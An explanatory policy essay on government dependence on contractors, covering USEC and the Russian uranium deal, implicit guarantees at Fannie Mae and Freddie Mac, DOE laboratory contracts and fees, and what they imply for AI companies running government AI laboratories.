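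Stiglitz had already seen this happen while the government still owned USEC. Russia offered to increase its sales substantially. USEC declined and, by Stiglitz's account, made a payment that he could only interpret as "hush money" to keep the agreement secret. Its representatives then told a meeting of officials that they would never slow the flow of uranium, unaware that some of those present knew about the deal. Neff dates the offer to July 1996 and says that Russia offered material from 18 tonnes of weapons uranium for the following year, but USEC would accept material from only 12.

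Private shareholders can't have caused that episode, because USEC had none yet. It was still a government corporation, which Congress had told to make a profit and prepare for sale, and its managers behaved accordingly. But the government could still give them orders, and later in 1996 it directed USEC to sign a five-year contract with Russia at fixed prices, with larger quantities each year.

Stiglitz doubted that regulation, or the threat of appointing another agent, would be enough to control a private owner. In June 1998, weeks before the sale, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that managers would have a duty to shareholders to maximise the company's value, and that this goal was "likely to conflict with national security".

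### What the Russian fuel cost USEC

Miller and Neff each published figures that allow a rough comparison.

| Dollars per SWU | Early 2000 (Miller) | Spring 2001 (Neff) |
|---|---|---|
| What USEC paid Russia | 88, including shipping | 90 |
| Price in new American contracts | 80–85 | About 105 |
| Average cost of USEC's own production | 95 or more | 105–110 |

GAO's figures for USEC's total payments support the first row, since they work out at about $85 per SWU in 1999.

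Russian fuel cost less than USEC's own production in both columns, but the production figures are averages that include wages and maintenance USEC had to pay anyway. Miller estimated that making one more unit cost about $60, except in the four summer months, when electricity was expensive. On that basis, USEC lost about $28 of possible profit on each Russian unit, and USEC said the total came to roughly $100 million a year.

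Neff rejected this reasoning. He argued that the low figure might hold for a small amount of extra production, but Russia was supplying 5.5 million units a year. To replace them all, USEC would have had to run its plants through the summer at a cost well above the Russian price. If Neff was right, USEC had a reason to want somewhat less Russian fuel, but not to lose all of it.

USEC's behaviour in 1999 fits that explanation. In the autumn it considered resigning as the government's agent unless it received $200 million over two years. GAO found that USEC was not losing money on the Russian fuel, because it was still selling most of its output under older contracts at higher prices. The $200 million would have replaced profits it had expected at the time of the sale. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson replied that the real need "may be much lower, or zero", and the government began interviewing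 possible replacements. In December USEC decided to stay and admitted that it would lose more by leaving.

The government had refused to pay, but it was in a weak position to judge the request because the Energy Department depended on USEC for information about USEC's own costs. A committee of officials was supposed to oversee the purchase and prepare a procedure for replacing USEC as agent. It had none when USEC threatened to leave, and officials told GAO that there were no minutes of its meetings. GAO recommended a contingency plan. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* recommendations page, the government never produced one and kept USEC as sole agent in 2002.

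When market prices rose, USEC wanted to buy more Russian fuel, at a steep discount. Under the formula it proposed in May 2000, a year later it would have been paying Russia about $73 and reselling at about $105. Neff feared that Russia would abandon such a bad bargain and stop destroying its warheads. *A Response to Thomas Neff’s ‘Decision Time for the HEU Deal’*, a defense of USEC published by the Arms Control Association, called the supposed conflict a fallacy, because governments pursue security goals through private companies every day. But governments usually pay companies for such work, whereas USEC's payment was whatever profit it could make by buying from Russia and selling to American customers.

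### What the public paid

The government faced the first cost of privatizing USEC within months. It had given the company about 73 million pounds of natural uranium, and USEC sold more of it each year as prices fell. Revenue from those sales rose from $25.9 million in the 1997 financial year to $101.6 million in 2000. Russia was also trying to sell natural uranium, but it faced low prices and import limits in the United States and Europe. It stopped deliveries in late 1998, and the US government paid $325 million for Russian uranium to restart them. USEC's sales were only one cause of the glut, but an agent whose only job was the Russian purchase would have had no reason to add to it.

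USEC had also promised the Treasury that it would keep both plants open until January 2005, with several exceptions. One allowed it to close a plant if its credit rating fell below investment grade, which its own managers could help to bring about. On February 3, 2000, with profits falling, USEC announced that it would buy back 20 million shares. Standard & Poor's cut its rating to junk the next day, and in June USEC said that it would stop enriching uranium at Portsmouth. Miller, who represented workers who stood to lose their jobs, accused the company of engineering the downgrade, though weak profits might have led to the same result without the buyback. In October the Energy Department announced $630 million of spending, part of it to keep the closed plant ready to restart.

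The downgrade also created a problem for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which certified the plants. The law barred it from issuing a certificate if doing so would harm the country's supply of enriched uranium, so it reviewed USEC's finances. But USEC was very hard to punish because it was the only American enricher. The commission's chairman concluded that taking the certificate away would itself harm the supply, and the commission took no action.

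By then USEC had no clear way to replace its old technology. The Energy Department had spent more than $1.7 billion on a laser-based method, which USEC had told the government it would put into use after the sale. USEC suspended the work in June 1999, less than a year after the sale, and eventually turned to an American centrifuge design. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uranium Enrichment Company Files for Bankruptcy, Stock Collapses* (2014), USEC originally wanted a $2 billion federal loan for the new plant. *USEC saved from bankruptcy* (Guinn, 2012) noted that the Energy Department instead offered up to $280 million in 2012 and took ownership of the plant as part of the deal.

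The main argument for helping USEC was now military. American warheads need regular supplies of tritium, a radioactive gas that decays, and the reactors that make it for the government generally cannot use foreign-enriched fuel to do so. *Potential sources of nuclear fuel for tritium production* (Holt and Nikitin, 2012), a Congressional Research Service report, listed several alternatives, including diluting surplus American weapons uranium and finding another operator for Paducah. Each had legal limits or might need a large subsidy. Holt and Nikitin also doubted the Energy Department's claim that a domestic enricher would help to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

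In 2012 and 2013 the Department of Energy made four uranium deals that supplied USEC with cash. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) raised legal concerns about all of them. In the largest, the department gave USEC depleted uranium to enrich again. Estimates of the uranium's value ranged from zero to $300 million, and the department valued it at zero.

USEC stopped enriching uranium in May 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. Between those dates, the last Russian fuel arrived, completing the purchase of all 500 tonnes. While it lasted, the programme supplied enough fuel for half of America's reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *US Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The officials GAO interviewed in 2000 were also satisfied with USEC as an agent, because it always paid Russia and accepted shipments on time. Stiglitz and Neff were right about the company's incentives, but the purchase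 went through despite those incentives, with the help of $325 million and repeated government intervention.

### Would another owner have done better?

USEC's defenders blamed the market. William Timbers, its chief executive, told the 2000 hearing that since the sale enrichment prices had dropped 15% and world demand had fallen 18%, while summer electricity prices at Paducah had tripled. A second slump followed the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, when the price of enriched uranium fell by more than 30%, according to Mining Technology's *American Centrifuge Plant*.

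This is a good defence of the company's losses. Any owner would have had two ageing plants, and Russian fuel had replaced nearly half of their output. A government corporation would probably have closed one of them too, but it would not have needed to pay dividends or service the debt from the share sale. Neff estimated that interest, dividends and headquarters costs added about $13 to each SWU that USEC sold. The slump also doesn't explain why USEC turned down Russian uranium in 1996, or why the government made itself so dependent on one company.

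That dependence may cost the government more than anything it paid USEC. Since Paducah closed, the United States has had no plant that can enrich uranium for military use. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports that existing stocks should last until the 2040s and that the government expects its programme for a new supply to cost about $140 billion through 2105. The government would probably have had to spend much of that under any owner, because Paducah could not have run forever.

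### When lenders expect a rescue

At the 2000 hearing, Representative Bart Stupak mentioned a report that recommended USEC's junk bonds on the grounds that the government would not let the company fail. Economists call such a belief an implicit guarantee. It proved wrong in 2014, when holders of USEC's debt had to exchange much of it for shares. But as long as lenders hold the belief, a company can borrow cheaply for projects that would otherwise look too risky.

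Suppose a company has $10 billion of its shareholders' money and borrows $100 billion to build a project. After a year, there is a three-in-four chance that the project will be worth $120 billion and a one-in-four chance that it will be worth $70 billion. On average it will be worth $107.5 billion, less than the $110 billion it cost, so nobody should build it. But the lenders expect a rescue and charge only 3% interest.

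| Billions of dollars | Success (3 in 4) | Failure (1 in 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the project | 120 | 70 | 107.5 |
| Repaid to lenders | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| Shareholders' gain or loss | +7 | −10 | +2.75 |
| Cost to taxpayers | 0 | 33 | 8.25 |

The shareholders gain on average from a project that loses money on average, because taxpayers cover most of the loss if it fails. Without the expected rescue, lenders would have to charge 14% interest to earn the same average return. The shareholders would then keep only $6 billion even if the project succeeded, less than the $10 billion they put in, so they would not build it. The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper, and it can also make a bad project profitable for the people who decide whether to go ahead.

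### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress created Fannie Mae as a federal agency in 1938 and made it a shareholder-owned company under a 1968 law, partly to get its debts off the federal budget. It chartered Freddie Mac in 1970. Both companies buy mortgages from lenders, who can then lend the money again. They package many of the loans into securities and guarantee investors against default. Before 2008 they also borrowed to hold huge mortgage portfolios. In return for their privileges, they had a public duty to keep mortgage money available, including to poorer households.

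Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's bonds stated that the government did not guarantee them. Investors gave more weight to the companies' federal charters, tax exemptions and Treasury credit lines, and to the five directors the president appointed to each board. Wayne Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2005 that the implicit guarantee lowered the companies' borrowing costs by about 0.4 percentage points but lowered mortgage rates by only about 0.07 points. Shareholders and managers kept much of the benefit that was supposed to justify the arrangement.

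The guarantee also let them operate with very little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. The law required capital equal to 2.5% of the mortgages they held and 0.45% of those they guaranteed for others. At the end of 2007 the two companies had about $83 billion of capital against more than $5 trillion of debt and guarantees, so losses of less than 2% would have wiped it out.

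The safety regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, was weak partly because Congress had designed it that way. The companies paid for it, but Congress set its budget every year, which it did not do for the main bank regulators. The office could not freely raise the minimum capital requirements or close a company that had failed. The companies spent about $170 million on lobbying in the decade to 2008. In 2006 the regulator reported that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had tried to get its funding cut until its director was replaced. It also reported that they had prompted a congressional request to investigate the regulator while it was examining Fannie Mae's accounts.

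Those accounts were badly wrong. Freddie Mac admitted in 2003 that it had understated its profits by about $5 billion, largely to make its growth look smooth. Its new auditor, rather than the regulator, had found the problem. Fannie Mae had overstated its profits by $6.3 billion. In 1998 it had put off about $200 million of expenses, which raised its earnings per share to just the level at which executives received their full bonuses. It paid a $400 million penalty in 2006.

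House prices then collapsed, and the government took control of both companies in September 2008. The Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion. Ordinary shareholders lost nearly everything, but holders of the companies' bonds and guaranteed securities received full payment, as they had expected. The companies later paid the Treasury about $300 billion in dividends, more than it had put in. The guarantee still had a cost, because in 2008 taxpayers took on a risk that no private investor would have accepted on those terms.

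The housing crash would have hurt any owner, and banks with no special charter also failed. The guarantee mattered more to the size of the losses, because without it lenders would probably have demanded more capital or higher interest long before the two companies reached $5 trillion.

### AI companies with public shareholders

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance. USEC's history applies to Anthropic only in part, because no law makes Anthropic the sole supplier of anything and the Pentagon can buy from its rivals. The comparison would be much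 closer if a national project relied on one listed company for an essential task, especially if only that company knew what the work cost.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are more relevant to how AI companies borrow. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing, then withdrew the remark. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. If a company becomes important enough to national security, lenders may not believe that. An explicit loan guarantee would be easier to control, because federal law has required agencies since 1990 to budget for the expected cost in advance, and the government can charge a fee and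 set a limit.

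## How contractor-operated laboratories are directed and paid

USEC's managers repeatedly had to choose between doing what the government wanted and earning more for their shareholders. A contractor that runs a government laboratory faces that choice less often, because the government pays nearly all the costs. The contractor's stake is a yearly fee, usually no more than a few per cent of the budget, and the chance to keep the contract.

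The Energy Department spent nearly $19 billion in the 2015 financial year through 22 management and operating contracts, the contracts for running its laboratories and weapons plants. That was three-quarters of the department's spending, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Directs DoE to Explore M&O Contracting Alternatives*.

### The contract, step by step

As the site's owner, the department decides what the laboratory is for and sets its work programme and budget each year. It also keeps a field office of its own employees at each laboratory to supervise daily operations.

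The contractor picks the director, with the department's approval, and hires staff without many of the federal limits on pay and recruitment. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) traces the model to the Second World War, when many people doubted, as they still do, that the government could recruit enough scientists under its own rules.

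The government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs, including salaries. In practice, the contractor draws the money as it needs it. GAO warned in July 2025 that this puts funds at risk because contractors may withdraw money without first submitting an invoice for review. Auditors check the spending afterwards. The department's inspector general set up a division for these audits in 2021, but GAO found that the inspector general had substantially underestimated the resources it would need.

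Officials grade the contractor's work at the end of each year, and the grade determines part of the fee. In 2019 GAO found that the 2016 evaluations covered technical and administrative performance more fully than cost, and that the cost information was too limited to help officials decide whether to extend a contract.

The last step is to extend the contract or put it out to bid. A term may last up to five years, and the department can renew it after a review. Some contractors stay for decades. The contract for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory dates from 1964. Competitions can attract few bidders. The department's 15 largest contracts drew a median of three offers, and one competition drew only one, the construction magazine ENR reported, citing another GAO audit. Officials also tend not to question the model itself. For 16 of the 22 contracts in 2015, they had considered only whether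 to extend the contract or hold a competition for it.

### Why the first contractors took the work

The army first planned to put the scientists at Los Alamos in uniform. Several physicists objected, and the University of California employed the scientists instead. The university's role was more to pay them and give them some independence from the army than to manage the laboratory.

The government paid costs instead of agreeing a price because no company could sensibly have quoted one for work like DuPont's wartime plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. DuPont learned what the project was for only in November 1942. Its people spent three days reviewing the research in Chicago and reported grave difficulties but "no apparent fatal obstacles". The company twice stressed that it had no experience in the field, and signed a preliminary contract on December 21 because the government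 insisted. DuPont was building a plant to make about a pound of plutonium a day, but according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, which it drew up with the government in September 1943, scientists had by then made about four-millionths of a pound.

DuPont took a fee of one dollar for its wartime work on the bomb programme. The company was still sensitive to charges that it had profiteered in the First World War, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. It also offered the government all its patents and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. The government took years to pay the dollar. Soon after it did, DuPont agreed to build the hydrogen bomb plant for another dollar, Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported.

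Sandia, in New Mexico, began as the branch of Los Alamos that assembled bombs. By 1948 the University of California wanted to stop running it because its regents thought a university should not make weapons in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, wanted AT&T to take over. AT&T owned both a research laboratory and a manufacturer, Western Electric. In a letter to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, Truman (1949) called the job a chance to render "an exceptional service in the national interest".

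Four months earlier, the Justice Department had sued to break up the combination of companies that made AT&T suitable to run Sandia. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) recounts how Wilson sought assurances that running the laboratory would not count against AT&T in court, and insisted on taking no profit and no fee. Furman wrote this history for Sandia and gives considerable weight to AT&T's sense of public duty. The lawsuit still went ahead, and ended in 1956 with AT&T more tightly regulated but still owning Western Electric. Over the years, the Defense Department became AT&T's ally in antitrust cases. A contractor that takes no fee may therefore still have something to gain. The AI companies that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating in 2026 might also see advantages in doing the government a favour.

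The commission's negotiator, General James McCormack, wanted to pay AT&T a fee, arguing that the commission could then criticise the work and "make AT&T pay for blunders". Fred Lack of Western Electric refused the fee. He wanted a contract of about a page, and thought that a company working without a fee should be free to follow "good industrial practice" instead of a detailed list of permitted costs. Lack largely prevailed, and the government would reimburse everything except losses from wilful misconduct or bad faith by the corporation's controlling officers.

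The company that AT&T's manufacturing arm created to run Sandia had $1,000 of capital, which it put into savings bonds. In 1979 the laboratory's staff showed a visiting federal marshal a box that held all the company's assets. The government had no fee to withhold and almost no assets to seize, so it depended on AT&T's competence and concern for its reputation. Furman thought the arrangement worked very well. AT&T ran Sandia until 1993.

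### Rules for a laboratory that sells nothing

Sixteen of the Energy Department's laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs, the legal category for research bodies that contractors run for a sponsoring agency. A standard clause in the department's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center Sponsoring Agreement* (2024) makes the operating contract the agreement between the department and the center.

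An agency may create such a centre only for a long-term need that neither its own staff nor existing contractors can meet as effectively. The centre gets unusual access to government employees, facilities and data, including other companies' confidential data. In return, it must work in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It must not use its access to compete with private firms. The older rules described such competition as "not the Government's intent", while the current text, *FAR Overhaul*, forbids it. The Energy Department posted its version in August 2025 as *RFO Part 35 Model Text* (2025).

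Suppose the government built a data centre and hired OpenAI or Anthropic to train frontier models there. The ban on competing for federal contracts covers the laboratory but exempts its parent company, so the parent could keep selling its own models to anyone, including the government. The laboratory could not bid against other AI companies for most federal work, or use the government's chips to sell a chatbot.

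The knowledge people gain at the laboratory would be much harder to control. Its researchers might see rivals' confidential test results, or discover which training methods work at a scale no private company can afford, and then take a job with the parent company. AT&T limited such problems at Sandia by accepting a contract that, until 1983, barred it from profiting from sales to the laboratory, except sales of communications equipment. An AI company might refuse similar terms, since the knowledge could be worth far more to it than any fee.

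Two other conditions would be awkward for AI. The laboratory may not do "quantity production or manufacturing" unless legislation authorises it, and someone would have to decide whether running a model for every federal office counts as production. The government must also have enough in-house expertise to judge the laboratory's work objectively, which is hard when most AI experts work for a handful of companies.

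### Who pays after an accident

AT&T and its subsidiaries would not run Sandia without protection from lawsuits. The government's chief accounting officer agreed that the Atomic Energy Commission could promise to cover claims from outsiders, even if the contractor had been negligent and even if the cost exceeded the money Congress had set aside. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave such promises a general legal basis, and since 1988 the Energy Department has had to include one in every contract that carries a risk of nuclear accident.

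The indemnity covers the contractor, its suppliers and anyone else who might be liable, even if they caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, as the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains. It also covers sabotage and terrorism, but not acts of war. The department can commit the money before Congress appropriates it. The limit for one accident in the United States rose to $16.6 billion in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), and the department may grant these indemnities until the end of 2065. If the damage exceeded the limit, Congress would have to decide how to compensate people.

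The main argument for indemnifying contractors so generously is that victims get paid without having to prove which company was at fault. Indemnity also persuades competent firms to take dangerous work, but it removes most of their financial incentive to prevent accidents. Congress restored some of that incentive with civil penalties for safety violations, capped at a year's fees for nonprofit contractors, and criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations.

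Price-Anderson covers only nuclear accidents, so it would not protect a company running an AI laboratory. The government could offer an indemnity under Public Law 85-804, a separate law for national defence contracts, but it would not have to. Negotiators would also have to define an AI accident. A radioactive release has a location and a measurable dose, whereas a model that broke into other people's systems might do damage in several countries before anyone traced it.

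### When would a contractor stop work?

Once the government covers accident damage, the fee becomes the main financial influence on a contractor's decisions. Let *C* stand for the allowable costs, *B* for the base fee, which the contractor receives whatever its grade, and *A* for the largest award fee it could earn. The grade, *g*, runs from 0 to 1. The government pays

payment = *C* + *B* + *g* × *A*

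A hypothetical AI laboratory spends $3 billion a year and pays its contractor a base fee of $10 million plus an award fee of up to $60 million. With a perfect grade, the contractor receives $70 million on top of its costs. Each tenth of the full grade is worth $6 million.

Suppose a safety test gives a worrying result in the middle of a training run. Pausing would remove the danger, but the laboratory would miss a deadline and its grade would fall to 0.8, costing the contractor $12 million. If the run continues and nothing goes wrong, the contractor keeps the full fee. If there is an accident, the grade falls to zero and the contractor loses $60 million. If the chance of an accident is *p*, the contractor's expected loss from continuing is *p* × $60 million, so pausing is better for it financially only if *p* is above 12 ÷ 60, or 20%.

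The government has more to lose. An accident would do $2 billion of damage, and a pause would cost $60 million in delay. It would want to pause whenever *p* × $2,000 million is more than $60 million, which means whenever *p* is above 3%. (Counting the fee it would save in each case lowers that to about 2.5%.)

| Chance of an accident | Contractor's expected loss if work continues (a pause costs it $12 million) | Government's expected loss if work continues (a pause costs it $60 million) | Who wants to pause? |
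|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.6 million | $20 million | Neither |
| 5% | $3 million | $100 million | Only the government |
| 15% | $9 million | $300 million | Only the government |
| 25% | $15 million | $500 million | Both |

When the risk is between 3% and 20%, a contractor that cares only about its fee will continue when the government would want it to pause, so oversight has to cover that range. At a 10% risk, continuing instead of pausing leaves the contractor an expected $6 million better off and the government an expected $140 million worse off.

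A bigger penalty could bring the contractor's threshold down to 3% only if an accident cost the contractor $400 million, almost six times its yearly fee. Few firms would accept that risk for a chance to earn $70 million.

It would be cheaper to stop punishing pauses. If a justified pause cost the contractor only $1.8 million, its threshold would also be 3%. But a contractor that was behind schedule could then claim to be pausing for safety, and officials would need to know enough to tell the difference.

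The threat of losing the contract could also lower the contractor's threshold substantially. If an accident also cost the contractor five more years of award fees, or $300 million, its total loss would be $360 million and its threshold would fall to about 3.3%. The threat works only if the contractor believes the government would replace it, and if the managers who make the decision expect to stay long enough to care about the loss.

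The example leaves out reputation, conscience and the possibility that an accident would hurt laboratory staff first, all of which make contractors more careful than the formula implies. The example also assumes that everyone agrees on the risk. In practice the contractor's own staff estimate it, and a manager with $12 million at stake has a reason to prefer the researcher who puts the risk at 2%.

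### Do fees change what contractors do?

The government has used award fees for decades, but there is little evidence that they work. In 2005 Congress's auditors studied the Pentagon's award-fee contracts and found that contractors typically received about 90% of the available fee, even on programmes that were late and over budget. If nearly every contractor gets 90%, the fee can't reward good work or punish bad work.

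Cost growth at the Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office suggests something similar. In July 2026 GAO reported that the office more often used contract types that left more of the risk with the government, and that these contracts had the greatest cost growth. This does not prove that the contract types caused the growth. Officials tend to choose them for jobs with unpredictable costs, and those jobs would probably overrun under any terms.

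Economic theory also gives a reason to expect trouble from large fees. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when only some parts of a job are easy to measure, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. A missed training deadline is easier to see than a slightly less careful safety evaluation, at least until something goes wrong. AT&T avoided this problem at Sandia by refusing a fee, but that left McCormack with no fee to withhold.

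A good test would compare the same laboratory under a small fee and a large one. Los Alamos after 2006 comes closest, but too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the fee.

### Too many inspectors, or the wrong ones?

Many people who have studied the laboratories think the government already interferes too much. In 2013 a National Academies committee described the relationship between the three nuclear weapons laboratories and their parent agency as broken. The same year, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the liberal Center for American Progress and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation complained that the Energy Department employed hundreds of people in site offices to second-guess routine business decisions.

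Congress then set up its own inquiry, the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015), which reached unanimous conclusions and made "rebuilding trust" one of its main themes. The commission wanted to return to the original arrangement, in which the government decides what work it wants and funds it, and the laboratory decides how to do it. The laboratories would get more freedom in exchange for openness about their results. Ambrose (2016) reports in *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* that the Energy Department largely agreed, and that a long series of earlier studies had found the same dysfunction. These repeated findings suggest that the problem was hard to fix.

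In *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, accepted that red tape might hurt productivity but argued that the weapons laboratories still needed firm supervision. The commission and POGO were partly talking about different laboratories. E&E News reported that the commission's chairs told Congress relations were less "broken" at the laboratories under the department's Office of Science, which mostly do civilian research.

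The commission's approach depends on contractors being able to find their own faults. Since 2002 the Energy Department has moved towards relying on "contractor assurance systems". Under these, the contractor monitors its own performance, reports problems and corrects them, while officials check that the system works. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government on management, warned that some of these systems were much more mature than others.

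GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) suggests that the warning still holds. GAO studied the cleanup office, which spends about 95% of its roughly $8 billion budget on contractors, according to Exchange Monitor's *GAO finds gaps in EM oversight of contractor performance*. Officials had to judge whether each contractor's system was effective, but neither the department nor the office had defined "effective". Every field office in the study reported recurring problems. Camden (2026), in *GAO Urges DOE to Address Nuclear Cleanup Contractor Oversight Recommendations*, pointed out that contractors at Hanford and in Idaho received "effective" ratings despite poor performance and safety issues. The finding doesn't refute the commission, because cleanup sites are not research laboratories, but it does show that giving contractors more freedom based on such ratings is risky.

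Both complaints can be true, because officials may spend too much time approving purchases and travel, which rarely matter, and too little on the occasional decision that could cause a disaster. In the invented example, the government gains almost nothing from checking the laboratory's invoices a third time. It needs people who can judge from a test result whether the risk is nearer 2% or 10%. The contractor running an AI laboratory would want to hire most of the same people, at salaries the civil service cannot match.

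## What happened when laboratory contractors were replaced or removed

Sites where a government changed the contractor but kept almost everything else help show how much the contractor matters. The US Energy Department replaced the operator of Los Alamos in 2006 and again in 2018. Britain took back the company that runs Sellafield, its most hazardous nuclear site, in 2016, and the company that makes its nuclear warheads in 2021.

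### Los Alamos: a larger fee and a burst drum

The University of California was Los Alamos's only contractor until May 31, 2006, according to the Department of Energy's *Audit of Contract Transition Activities at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007). After years of security lapses at the laboratory, the department had put the contract out to bid, hoping that industrial firms would bring more discipline. The contract went to Los Alamos National Security, a for-profit company whose members were the university and three engineering firms, Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and URS.

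The company could earn far more than the university had. The National Academies put the increase at about $35 million in 2011, a figure from the federal manager at Livermore, the California weapons laboratory where a similar consortium had replaced the university. About 30% of the fee was fixed, and the rest depended on performance. Good performance could also extend the seven-year contract by up to thirteen years. According to GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report* (2019), GAO had advised the department in 2005 to evaluate such extensions at Sandia before using them elsewhere, but the department did not wait.

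In 2011 technicians at Los Alamos lined up eight plutonium rods to take a photograph. Putting too much plutonium too close together can start a nuclear chain reaction, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby. In June 2013 the laboratory stopped most work in its plutonium building because of weaknesses in criticality safety, the precautions that prevent such accidents. The shutdown lasted until September 2016. Although it began nearly two years after the photograph, the laboratory imposed it on itself, which a contractor that cared only about its fee would have been reluctant to do.

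On February 14, 2014, a drum of plutonium-contaminated waste burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository about 2,150 feet below the New Mexico desert. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with nitrate salts and an organic cat litter, which reacted and heated up. This accident and a separate one there the same month closed the repository for nearly three years. GAO put the recovery costs at "hundreds of millions of dollars".

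The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, could have paid the company $63.4 million for 2014. The Associated Press (2014) reported from agency documents that it paid $6.25 million. *More WIPP Fallout*, by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, put the fixed part of the fee at $17 million, so the agency must have withheld some of that too.

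The grades behind the cut were very uneven. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) rated the weapons work "Very Good" and operations "Unsatisfactory". The laboratory completed all 127 of its main weapons milestones, though officials had renegotiated one because the plutonium building was shut. It had "Star" status in the department's workplace safety scheme, and its summer students had no recordable injuries. These safety results were real, but they reflected everyday accidents and did not indicate the danger from the drum.

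The company lost $57 million in fees that year, much less than the accident cost the public. It lost more when its contract, which could have run until 2026, ended in 2018. GAO reported that the company missed its safety requirements from 2012 through 2015 and so could not earn more years on the contract. At the 2014 maximum fee, eight more years would have been worth about $500 million.

The threat of a loss that size should make a contractor careful, but this company may not have taken it seriously, even though it was in the contract from the start. In *LANS' performance award fees for FY 2014* (2014), a letter to the energy secretary, POGO complained that officials had granted earlier extensions by waiving their own performance standards. Severe fee cuts were also rare. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported only three cases in which a department contractor had received less than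 half of its incentive fee, and two of them involved the repository's closure.

Four teams bid for the new contract in 2018. Triad National Security, which consists of the University of California, Texas A&M and the nonprofit research organisation Battelle, won a five-year contract with five one-year options. NNSA expected the lower fee to save $76.1 million over ten years, against $14.8 million for running the competition. It also added a clause requiring the contractor to improve safety culture. Officials told GAO that safety culture was a key reason for the competition, but they left it out of the report to Congress on the competition's benefits.

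The results so far are mixed. GAO (2022) found that Triad had improved how it handled reports of safety problems, but that several incidents and injuries showed it had not fully learned from past errors.

### Sellafield: a contract the government could leave

Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, stores most of Britain's plutonium and large amounts of waste from the country's earliest reactors. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, has owned the site since 2005. In November 2008 it transferred ownership of Sellafield Ltd, the company that runs the site, to a private consortium called Nuclear Management Partners. The consortium's members were the British firm Amec, the French nuclear company Areva, and URS, which was also a partner at Los Alamos.

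The agreement could last 17 years. The authority reimbursed Sellafield Ltd's costs and paid it fees, which the consortium could take out as dividends. The fees came to £237 million over the first five-year term, according to *Progress on the Sellafield site* (2015), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor. The authority also paid for the people the consortium sent, including £11 million for executives in 2011–12 and £25.1 million for other experts the following year.

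The authority wanted the consortium mainly for its leadership, but in 2013 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, concluded that the consortium had not provided it. Taxpayers also carried nearly all the financial risk, because subcontractors were reimbursed for their costs on all but one of the major projects. The estimated cost of one waste-treatment plant rose from £1.3 billion to £2.7 billion in fifteen months.

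The authority still kept the consortium for a second term in September 2013. It admitted that performance had been worse than expected but said it had no better option at the time. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 2015), the Labour MP Tom Greatrex criticised ministers for allowing this after auditors had warned of poor projects in 2012. The National Audit Office's *Managing risk reduction at Sellafield* was less clear than he suggested, because it criticised some projects but also said that it was too early to judge the consortium and that the authority had inherited decades of neglect.

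After more criticism from the committee, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority began a review in March 2014 that compared keeping the consortium, finding another one and taking the company back. Ministers approved the takeover in January 2015, and Sellafield Ltd became a government subsidiary in April 2016. Leaving the contract cost only about £430,000 because the authority could end it at any time. The authority later explained that it first had to satisfy itself and the government that it had a better model. It was not ready to use the exit clause until it had a replacement, whereas the US government never prepared one for USEC.

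The first results looked very good. The National Audit Office's *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* (2018) compared the major projects at similar stages in 2015 and 2018.

| Nine major projects | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected delay | 439 months (93% over plan) | 165 months (31% over plan) |
| Expected cost above original budget | 60% | 29% |

Managers partly credited the improvement to the end of "fee-earning pressure". But it began in 2014–15, while the consortium still owned the company. The review that threatened to remove the consortium may have helped. The auditors pointed out that more realistic budgets and schedules would make projects look better even if nobody worked any faster.

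Ending the fee unexpectedly weakened the checks on efficiency savings. The fee may not have made the site more efficient, but because it depended on savings, the authority had a reason to check the consortium's claims and did so. After 2016 neither the authority nor Sellafield Ltd checked reported savings properly, and the figures could include windfalls such as a cut in local property taxes.

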